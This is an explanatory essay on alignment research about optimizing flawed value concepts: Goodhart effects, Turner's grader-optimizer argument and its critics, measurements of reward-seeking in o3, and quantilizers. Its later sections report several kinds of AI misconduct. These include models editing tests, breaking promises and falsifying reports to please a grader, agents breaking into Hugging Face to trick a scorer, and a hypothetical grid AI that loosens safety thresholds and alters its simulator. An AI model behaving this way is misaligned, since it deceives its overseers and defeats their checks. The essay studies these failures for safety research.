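The faces end up tiny because the designers didn't constrain the size of a smile. If each face takes an amount m of matter and the AI has M to work with, it can make M/m faces, so it makes the most faces by making m as small as possible. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained ones to extreme values. For example, making people as safe as possible would drive their freedom to zero.

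Obvious patches tend to lead to other extreme behavior. Yudkowsky imagines an AI told to fill a cauldron. Its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the building. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If they give it a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, extra water no longer raises its score directly. But the AI might keep building machines that refill the cauldron, because this raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

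A designer may also be wrong about where a goal's maximum lies, even when the goal contains no noise. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and other subjects, describes this case. The designer considers a set of options, finds that a pleasant one has the highest U, and concludes that an AI maximizing U will do pleasant things. But the AI searches a larger set and finds an option with a higher U and a much lower V.

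In 2009 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing what it observes. He expected this to lead to science and art, because discovering a law or a pattern lets one describe many observations briefly. Yudkowsky pointed out an easier way to get these gains. The AI could build a device that encrypts a long string of ones, so that the output looks random and the AI can't compress it, and then have the device reveal the key. The string would then compress to almost nothing, and the AI could repeat the process with a new key.

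Most of these are goals that someone could write in a sentence. A concept learned from a great deal of data might well cover the size of the smiles and who should be smiling. Arbital warns that we should still worry about where a utility function's maximum lies even when the function is large and learned, particularly once the AI becomes more capable and can reach options it didn't have during training. This seems right, but it is a weaker point than the one about smiles, where it is easy to see what pushes the score to an extreme.

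Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that human values are complex. He writes that if they were simple enough to specify in full, the most extreme solution would be what people really wanted. So he and Wentworth agree about what an exact formula would achieve, and differ mainly over how likely anyone is to find one.

### Making the concept robust first

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) imagine one AI that contains a model of human values and a second AI that acts to get high scores from that model. They argue that engineers should make the model of values as adversarially robust as they can, because this makes it safer to optimize. A model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving correct answers on inputs chosen to make it fail.

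Much research on this kind of robustness covers only small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Mazeika drop that restriction, because an optimizer could use any input that works and there may be no person watching. They argue that if fooling the model of values becomes hard enough, the second AI will be driven to pursue the intended goal instead. The model can therefore still contain some errors, as long as they are harder to find than good plans. This standard is easier to meet than exact agreement, but it depends on the optimizer, so a model that is robust enough for one AI may not be robust enough for its successor.

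FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, was fairly pessimistic about meeting such a standard in time. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a 20% chance that someone will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it will happen afterward, and a 35% chance that it never will. "Solve" here means only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These estimates were subjective guesses and are more than three years old.

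The same researchers rejected the common hope that systems would become robust on their own as they became more capable, partly because they had beaten a Go program that was far better than any human. They were most worried about methods in which one network scores another during training. Such training directly rewards the second network for exploiting its scorer's mistakes.

### Faces and noses

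Katja Grace thinks the worry about small errors dates from a time when people expected to write down values by hand (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022). In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component can ruin the result. For instance, an AI that knew everything about human values except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

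Grace replies that human faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But networks that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose, and almost none of the faces they produce look obviously wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and Grace thinks adults make a similar mistake when they try to list their values from memory and forget boredom. She thinks a network trained on plenty of examples would be unlikely to make that mistake. An AI's values might still differ slightly from human values after a lot of training, but she can't describe a slight difference that would be disastrous. Caring a little more about satisfaction than about joy doesn't seem disastrous to her.

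Critics answered that generating faces is the wrong test. A face generator produces typical faces, but an AI that searches for high-scoring plans uses its concept more like a face detector, which scores how facelike any image is. The image that a typical detector scores highest is not a face, and people who adjust images to maximize the score tend to get strange, dreamlike patterns.

A generator is meant to produce each image x with probability p(x | face), which is proportional to p(x) · p(face | x). The factor p(x) measures how common the image is, so it suppresses rare images. A search for the highest p(face | x) has no such factor. If one image in a trillion fools the detector completely, a generator will almost never produce it, but a strong enough search will find it.

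This also suggests an answer to Grace's request for an example of a slight but disastrous difference. A score could match human values on all but one plan in a trillion and still rank that terrible plan above all the others. Good performance on typical cases can't rule out such an error, although that doesn't show that training would produce one.

Grace's defenders pointed out that her claim was that learned models don't leave out anything important, not that face detectors were robust. The critics had not refuted that claim. The defenders also saw no need to use a concept as a detector on its own. Some image generators combine a detector's score with a model of what images normally look like, and an AI could similarly look for plans that are both good and realistic.

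The critics doubted that this would work for ambitious goals, because whatever keeps plans realistic also keeps them close to what people have done before. For instance, a typical essay is of little use to someone who wants an exceptionally good one. By this point the two sides largely agreed that networks can learn human concepts well. They were arguing about how an AI would use those concepts, which is also what Turner's proposal tries to change.

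### Are people dangerous to one another in the same way?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that the argument proves too much. If a slightly wrong set of values ruins the future under extreme optimization, then other people's values should ruin it too, because no two people have exactly the same ones.

Carlsmith reconstructs the argument from extremal Goodhart as follows. Two sets of values agree about familiar situations, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger space of possibilities, where they no longer agree. If an outcome is the best possible by one set, we then can't infer how good it is by the other. We should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless by most people's values. This reasoning isn't limited to AIs or to large differences in values.

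Some human values agree in ordinary cases but diverge under strong optimization. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about many everyday choices, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future, people live in simulations without any contact with reality, and Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with that. Carlsmith even follows the argument to the point where a person can't trust their own future self, whose values may have shifted after reading a book or falling in love.

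Defenders of the argument can reply that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Defenders can also say that most people's personal wants are limited, so someone with vast resources would eventually have enough and start to care about everyone else. But if limited wants make people safe, designers could try to give AIs limited wants too.

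Carlsmith doesn't believe that people are this dangerous to one another. He thinks a great many humans would produce a future far better than a worthless one, and he wants to know what makes their differences tolerable, because some AIs might have the same feature. Grace argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point, so an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than a human stranger with the same power.

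One can also accept Carlsmith's conclusion. No person has ever been able to rearrange the universe to suit their own values, and it is far from obvious that anyone should be able to. If that conclusion is right, the comparison with people is a reason to limit how hard anyone optimizes and is no reassurance about AI.

The comparison is also imperfect because people can usually understand how other people's values differ from their own. Two people who disagree about the ideal future would probably both reject a universe full of molecular smiley faces, but a flawed learned concept might rank it first. Carlsmith's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that any difference in values, however small, is fatal. It does little to show that a learned concept's errors would be as mild as disagreements between people.

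## The case for agents that do not search for flaws in their own concept

Alex Turner accepts much of the case for robustness. In a series of essays from 2022, he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader (any procedure that scores plans) able to withstand a search by an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the agent. But he concluded that engineers should stop looking for such a grader, because they only need one if they build an agent that aims for high scores.

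He calls this kind of agent a grader-optimizer. The grader can be a person, a network or a mathematical function inside the agent. It doesn't have to exist, since an agent could look for the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated highest. Someone can also use a grader without being a grader-optimizer, as when a person thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. That person would be a grader-optimizer only if their whole aim were to find the plan that sounds as fun as possible.

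Turner expects a very strong search over real-world plans to exploit a grader for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe just as it would exploit a grader for human values. He therefore doesn't think the trouble comes from the complexity of human values, since simple goals would then be much easier to grade. He disagrees with Wentworth here. According to Turner, an agent that maximizes someone's judgment of whether it picked five flowers will go wrong even if that person knows exactly what flowers are, so the failure doesn't come from lacking a True Name for flowers.

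Turner grants that there may be graders whose highest-scoring plan is what people want, but he doesn't expect anyone to find one for an interesting task. A trivial grader can be safe. For example, if a grader gives a score of 1 to one exact way of sitting in a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to every other plan, an agent that maximizes the score will sit and chew gum. He therefore made a narrower claim, that nobody knows how to make an agent search all real-world plans for the highest score and return one that people wanted but could not have specified themselves.

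### Two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school, and who can change what he cares about. If she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, he becomes what Turner calls evaluation-child. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, he becomes value-child.

At first the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, and she rates hard work highly, so he works hard. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing, she gives slightly better ratings to plans that put her son near the gym. As evaluation-child gets better at predicting her ratings, he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Much later, when he is extremely intelligent, he studies how her judgment works and finds a flaw. If he writes certain symbols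 on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He has no reason to reject this plan, because he only wants a high rating.

Value-child also judges plans, and his judgment is also flawed. But a plan that merely fooled him into expecting hard work wouldn't get any work done, so by his own standards he has no reason to look for one. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives a similar example. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a supervillain plans to blow it up would not try to make themselves believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. They would judge that idea by what they care about now, which is the actual moon.

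This protection requires an agent that can think about its own thinking. A diamond-making AI could improve its methods, or it could search through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, some of which would trick it into believing that the simulation produces lots of diamonds. If the AI can predict that such a search will yield few real diamonds, it will work on its methods instead. Turner therefore thinks that one common simplification of Yudkowsky's diamond problem makes the problem harder. It assumes an agent that has unlimited computing power and never reasons about itself, which he thinks removes the agent's main defense.

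Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, put the point more formally. Let Eval be the agent's judgment of plans and U be what the agent would ideally want. Suppose the agent uses Eval to rate the plan "search all plans and carry out the one that Eval rates highest". The agent knows that Eval makes mistakes and predicts that Eval would probably overrate the winning plan, so it gives the search a low rating. Turner liked this account but denied that people have an ideal U behind their everyday values.

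He also sketched a diamond-making planner in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes at a time, and accepts one that raises the predicted amount of diamond. Turner said that the sketch leaves a lot out. As written, it would accept a change that raises the prediction by mistake as readily as a real improvement. Yudkowsky had pointed out this problem with small steps. The planner avoids the worst of the optimizer's curse only if it rarely samples very misleading changes.

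### Why the values can be imperfect

Turner uses "value" for anything that influences an agent's decisions in some range of situations, and he calls these influences shards. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules. One makes a person reach for candy when they see it, another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry, and another makes them salivate when they hear the word. Someone who lost the salivating rule would still like candy.

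On this view, no part of the person computes an overall candy score that anyone could maximize. Someone who searched for what would make the person's candy-related neurons fire hardest would probably find something strange that had little to do with candy. The person's liking for candy is still real. It guides their planning, and no part of them searches for ways to trigger it.

Even a large flaw can be harmless if the situations that trigger it are rare. Turner imagines a value that takes complete control when an agent sees a particular QR code and does nothing the rest of the time. He also describes a man who is kind to his wife except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this and isn't already there, he can stay away and try to change. A grader-optimizer would instead seek out the situations where a flaw in its grader gave it the highest score.

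Turner compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one of whom prefers pink diamonds and the other white. He would expect both to make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but he wouldn't expect any from a superintelligent AI that aims at high evaluations of its diamond-making. He uses this contrast to argue that being close to the right goal isn't what matters most. Carlsmith hoped something would explain why people's differences are tolerable, and this argument might. But the example is easy, because everyone agrees that pink and white diamonds are both diamonds.

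### How value-child can still be fooled

One commenter imagined value-child reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would help him concentrate, and asking a friend to operate. Value-child would die because he had badly overrated the plan. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claimed only that value-child isn't looking for such mistakes. He also conceded that value-child would be in trouble if someone controlled what he saw and wanted him to work less.

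An adversary can be part of the same agent. Turner suggests that a desire for luxury might lead an agent to justify buying a golden laptop on the grounds that the purchase stimulates the economy, a reason selected because it appeals to the agent's altruism. He thinks this is roughly motivated reasoning. He expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough to reach a compromise among its values, though this is more a hope than an argument.

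Ordinary errors still occur. If Turner is grumpy when he considers the best of three research projects, he may choose a worse one. He expects such errors to stay fairly small as long as nobody searches for large ones.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that grader-optimizers have the problem Turner described but didn't agree that the alternative avoids it. He argued that any AI that does impressive things will carry out plans that some process has selected very strongly, so its designers need a reason to expect that the process selects for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. A grader-optimizer might trick its grader, and value-child might have slightly wrong values. Shah thought Turner had compared a grader design that goes wrong with a value design that goes right.

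He asked why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistook them for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which led to diamonds at the time, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Such an AI optimizes for the wrong values without trying to fool anyone, including itself.

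Shah also doubted that it helps for an agent to consider only a few plans. A capable agent might compare just two or three, but it wouldn't choose them at random. If they closely resembled plans that people had already tried, this would be safer for a while, but eventually people will want something new from the AI. If the agent's values had guided it to those plans, any error in the values would already have affected which plans it considered.

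Turner answered that Shah was treating values like graders, in which a single flaw can ruin everything. Shah had said that he would be quite happy with an AI that had his current values, even though these probably differ a little from what he would value after long reflection. And an AI that lost one of the many rules behind its desire for diamonds would still make diamonds. But Shah was worried about values aimed at the wrong thing, such as pictures or quartz, which is a much more serious defect than a few missing rules. He had never claimed that values must be perfect.

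Charles Foster, who took Turner's side, argued that more has to go right with a grader-optimizer than with value-child. Designers of a grader-optimizer must make the agent aim at the grader's score and also find a grader that the agent can't exploit. Designers of value-child only have to give him the right aim. If both teams succeed in giving their agents the aim they chose, only value-child does what his designers wanted.

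Shah replied that the difficulties have a common source: people can't reliably judge the plans an AI produces. Trainers who misjudge plans will reward the wrong ones and so instill the wrong values, and if they could judge all plans correctly, they would already have a robust grader. He called this argument loose and suggested it might fail if trainers who have solved 80% of the problem can instill good values, while a safe grader requires solving more than 99% of it.

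Much of the dispute depends on whether that gap exists. There is some reason to think it does, because trainers only have to judge what the AI does during training, when it may still be fairly weak, while a grader has to withstand everything the AI ever thinks of. Shah responded that value-child might not stay safe as he became smarter either, since many people would probably harm themselves if they could edit their own brains. To avoid this, an agent would need to be cautious about changing itself, and Shah thought a grader could be just as cautious. It could reject any plan to make the agent much smarter without also improving the grader, and it could examine all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

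Foster came to think that value-child was the more promising design, but not obviously so. Shah slightly preferred grader-optimizers when people don't yet know what they want and would like the AI to follow a process for finding out.

### Mistakes by whose standard?

Shah's hardest example for Turner is an AI that really does value diamonds. It runs so many diamond factories that an efficiency gain of 0.001% is worth a lot. It thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the crystal, and must decide whether the product still counts as diamond. The AI has a strong incentive to find the cheapest thing that fits its concept. Shah saw little difference between this and searching for errors in the concept.

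Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI with brain-like motivation, argued in a comment on Turner's essays that an AI with a direct desire for diamonds will pursue diamonds as it understands them. Its programmer may see the result as a loophole, while by the AI's standards it is a clever new way of making diamonds. The AI and its programmer are still in conflict, but this is easy to miss if one looks only at the AI.

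Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of error, wrong estimates and wrong targets. Reflection helps an AI avoid wrong estimates, but it gives the AI no reason to correct a wrong target, because the target is not wrong by the AI's own standard. Turner would probably object that his agents have no formal target, only many influences on their decisions. But those influences still determine which crystals the AI makes, and people may not agree that the crystals are diamonds.

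Byrnes also thought that Turner's real complaint was about simple graders, which never change, ignore whether a plan seems sketchy, and must grade an enormous range of plans. He imagined a grader that compares each plan with a billion patterns and averages their grades. It would still work if it lost a few patterns, just as a liking for candy persists after the loss of a few rules. After the two talked, Turner blamed his own unclear writing and explained that he objected only to agents whose main or only aim is the grader's score.

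This settles most of that disagreement, since value-child can contain any number of complicated graders. But it doesn't make the billion-pattern grader a safe target, because losing a few patterns at random is a much weaker test than a search for the plan that the remaining patterns overrate most.

### Training desires too much or too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) returns to the question of where an AI's values come from. Byrnes considers an AI with one learning process that updates its beliefs about the world and another that updates its desires to fit a reward function, the programmers' rule for scoring how well things are going. Any such rule will have flaws. For example, if human praise counts as reward, the AI could get more of it by kidnapping people's families and demanding praise. The longer the second process runs, the better the AI's desires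 fit the rule, including its flaws. This would gradually turn value-child into something more like evaluation-child.

One remedy is to stop updating the AI's desires, or at least to do so in certain situations. Turner's diamond proposal relies on the AI eventually becoming smart enough to protect its desire for diamonds from further change. People do something similar. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked, because he doesn't want to acquire a desire for cigarettes.

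An AI that stops updating its desires still has to apply them to new situations. A concept like "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and a new possibility may fit some of them very well and others badly. A person would keep thinking about such a case and noticing how they felt. Byrnes doubts that an AI without human social instincts could do this and thinks it might extend the concept in a way that people would find bizarre. In his view, the concept seems to extend well only because people who ask whether something is "human flourishing" are mostly asking whether it seems good to them. He has no solution and sees problems whether or not the AI keeps updating its desires.

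One reader replied that Claude models already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, and that people learn much of their own morality from culture. Byrnes had anticipated part of this, noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange futuristic scenario may not be as new to a language model as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. He expects the resulting failures to be blatant but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

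Byrnes also doubts that early training would produce the right desire. Wentworth had hoped that an AI would learn the intended concept first because it is simpler than a model of how people give feedback. Byrnes compares the desire not to mislead people with the desire not to get caught misleading them. Both require a model of what other people believe, and he expects an AI to learn the second one first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. If he is right, stopping training early would preserve the desire not to get caught.

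### Whether trained agents aim at the score

Turner does not object to using graders during training. A reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking may have been about diamonds rather than the reward. In his exchange with Shah, he predicted that training wouldn't produce grader-optimizers. Researchers can now partly test this prediction.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. As capabilities training continued, the models reasoned more about how someone might be grading or overseeing them, even in games. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a skeptical response, quotes their statement that successful reward hacking (getting high scores by cheating) remained very rare. A model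 can also think about a grader without wanting its approval, just as a student can wonder what will be on the exam and still care about the subject.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained a copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that OpenAI's grader rewards one thing while OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. They then trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In one pair, the grader favored double quotation marks in code and the leaders favored single ones, or the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, their basic measure is

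R(grader favors double, leaders single) − R(grader favors single, leaders double).

A positive number means the model favors the grader. Documents about the grader alone would have been ambiguous, because a model that tries to please people might assume they like whatever the grader likes. As a check, the researchers trained models to please a particular authority and tried to detect which one. They mostly succeeded, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

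A further comparison covered four stages of o3's capabilities training, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. The models' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer tasks.

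The most striking results were about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task.

| Stage of o3's training | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion and leaders want honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and leaders want completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
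| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that cared about what its developers wanted should have kept more promises when the leaders wanted honesty. The late version kept fewer, much as evaluation-child would. A second test, where the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. But these results come from one training run, and the documents may have changed more than just the model's beliefs about the grader. The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Doing what a grader is known to like is also very different from searching for plans that fool it.

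Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues found that the average shift on short programming problems rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. They also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned in training, so the model was evidently using that representation.

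There is also evidence that agents search for ways to fool a grader. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the agents trying over several days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

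These findings count against Turner's prediction that training wouldn't produce grader-optimizers. They don't refute his argument that value-child would have no motive to fool himself, but they make it more important to explain how to train a value-child. Safety training may help. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than its training versions on reasoning about reward, probably because of its safety training. However, Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may only teach a reward-seeking model which behavior graders reward in particular settings. The model would then behave well in those settings but might still break its promises elsewhere.

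## The case for limiting how hard a concept is optimized

A flawed concept that ruins a search through 100,000 plans may do little harm in a search through 100, so designers who can't fix the concept can still shorten the search. On this view, a concept only has to hold up under as much optimization as its designers allow, and they accept a less capable AI as a result.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed the best-known way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the quantilizer, which chooses an action as follows:

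1. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behavior. This could be how often a person would take the action.
2. It ranks the actions by score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates ordinary behavior. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions people might take.

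The third and fourth steps give each action a probability of either zero or γ(a)/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the score leaves out. Then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

If ordinary behavior leads to disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A maximizer would cause a disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score. The designers don't need to know which actions are disastrous or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

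The random choice is essential. Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of a million actions, one of which is disastrous. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action makes that action a million times as likely, and it may be the disastrous one. Any strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely has the same weakness, because all of the hidden cost could fall on that action. Among strategies within this limit, the quantilizer gets the highest average score. Best-of-100 selection also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but its choice outranks 99.0% of ordinary actions on average, compared with 99.5% for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

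A limit on KL divergence is weaker, because KL divergence is an average. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time. KL penalties are also less reliable when errors have heavy tails. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constraint guarantees only the quantity it controls. For example, engineers who tune an AI's written instructions can limit how much text they change, but a small edit may still change its behavior a lot.

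### A larger target

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, argues that optimizing less hard makes more value targets acceptable. Suppose a concept's average error over ordinary plans is ε. A quantilizer's average error is then at most ε/q. If people can tolerate an average error of δ, they can use any concept for which

ε ≤ qδ.

For a tolerance of 1%, q = 0.1 allows an average error of 0.1%, and q = 0.01 allows 0.01%. As q approaches zero, only an exact concept is guaranteed to be good enough.

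Gillen wants the AI to limit its search according to how reliable its concept is. In his toy examples, which have 40 possible policies, q falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as the AI's information about true values improves. In some examples the AI also avoids the highest-scoring policies, because its estimates of their value are too noisy. He hopes such an AI could work on a single task, such as running an experiment, without a complete account of human values, because it would avoid outcomes whose value it was unsure about.

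This depends on having a good bound on the concept's error. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a network that reads handwritten digits, but its actual error is about 1.8%. An AI that relied on the 16% figure could hardly optimize at all. Even at q = 0.16, it could misjudge every case it selects without exceeding the bound. Designers can get tighter bounds from data, but these don't cover situations that never occur under ordinary behavior.

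Another approach lowers the scores of unfamiliar options without changing the search. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes this for best-of-n selection, penalizing answers whose scores are uncertain. This helps only if the system is uncertain about the answers it misjudges, the same weakness Yudkowsky saw in cautious AIs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining this approach with weaker optimization, because weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable score, and a reshaped score still fails under extreme optimization.

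### Goldilocks' law

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that optimizing a flawed objective by the right amount can do good, a result they call Goldilocks' law. If even slight optimization did harm, limiting it would be pointless.

In this model, a designer has a true reward function r* over outcomes and gives an AI a proxy r̂. The baseline V₀ is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

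A very capable AI that maximizes r̂ can do much worse than this. Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe requires r̂ to contain at least

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ ε)

bits of information about r*. Here V† is the level of true reward below which they call the result catastrophic, and ε is slightly above what the AI would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. Finally, p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome. A small p makes the bound large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to identify many safe ones.

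The formula can give a small minimum. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far higher, since describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, with perfect generalization within each group and none between groups. Someone who believes in natural abstractions would expect a learned concept to generalize much more widely.

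For Goldilocks' law, the AI chooses a mixture P of policies to maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e raised to λ times its expected proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At λ = 0, nothing changes and the result is V₀.

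The proof constructs a proxy r̂ = ηr* + noise, where η can be tiny and the noise is independent of r*. When λ rises slightly above zero, the noise is as likely to favor bad policies as good ones, while the ηr* term favors good ones. The average true reward therefore increases, provided the starting policies differ in true reward.

Stronger optimization can turn the benefit into harm. Suppose that about half of ordinary plans produce no diamond and half produce one carat, while one plan in a million causes damage worth 100 carats. If the concept scores these plans 0, 1 and 10 respectively, a strong enough search for the highest score will choose a damaging plan.

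| Optimization pressure λ | Chance of the damaging plan | Average value in carats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.03% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.2% | −0.45 |
| 2 | 99% | −99 |

The theorem shows only that, however little information the designer provides, some proxy and some λ together beat V₀. It doesn't establish whether the proxy engineers actually have is one of these, how high λ can safely go, or whether the improvement is large enough to notice. It assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and the proof relies on noise unrelated to the true reward, whereas a learned concept's errors could favor bad plans from the start. The catastrophe result rests on separate assumptions, so the two theorems together don't establish that optimizing a given real objective would first help and then harm, as in the table.

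### Asking the concept narrower questions

Christiano and colleagues want to keep the powerful search but require less of the concept. For example, people can ask whether the diamond in the vault is still on its pedestal without deciding what is valuable. If the answer is no, they can reject the plan even if they don't know how the AI meant to fool the camera.

They suggest that even very narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a general and powerful AI. Roughly, the AI would use its concepts to check that people remain safe, in familiar circumstances and able to think for themselves, and people would make the large judgments later. Nobody would use the AI's concept of a good outcome to rank futures unlike anything people have seen.

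This avoids many borderline cases. If a plan would fill the vault with carbon-14 crystals, people don't have to decide whether those are diamonds, because they can reject any plan for which the answer isn't clearly yes. For training data, Christiano and colleagues similarly don't mind if evaluators often decline to judge, as long as enough confident judgments remain.

But the search still puts optimization pressure on the narrow concepts, and a strong planner could exploit a reporter that is a human simulator. Narrow questions also may not cover everything people need to judge well later. "Has anyone manipulated this person?" is a broader question than "Is this person alive?", and an AI could badly damage someone's judgment without putting them in physical danger.

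### Learning preferences during deployment

The result about catastrophe applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the AI learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues propose that the AI keep learning what people want while it works. People could give feedback on what they see it do, and the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. It could also learn about their wishes from its surroundings.

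This should reduce how much information the designer has to provide at the start. People would only have to judge the options that come up in the actual environment, instead of identifying safe outcomes for every possible one. They could also correct mistakes as they discovered them. But Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

Their example of an AI that manages an energy grid shows one way it might not. The AI's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when sensor readings become dangerous, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Engineers who saw fewer outages and good test results might give it positive feedback until a major blackout.

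The AI can also change the preferences it is learning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* discusses recommendation systems, whose suggestions alter what their users do. If such a system keeps learning from its users' choices, it learns partly from its own influence on them. Regular feedback works best when mistakes are visible and reversible, and when the AI has little power over the people giving the feedback.

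### Finding a safe base distribution

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Turner also objects that quantilizing leaves both the base distribution and the threshold unspecified. Gillen's answer is to imitate people and set the threshold by how uncertain the AI is about their values.

People sometimes cause disasters, and an imitation of them may do so more often. If the real rate under the base distribution is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause disasters 1% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would have to examine about three million plans without finding a disastrous one. They would also have to recognize a disastrous plan, which is hard if it involves something like a tampered camera.

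The bound also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. People's ordinary actions may have benefits that the score leaves out, and selecting for a high score could remove them. If these hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. The quantilizer therefore best suits limited tasks where the main worry is that something unusual will go badly wrong.

### How much capability is lost

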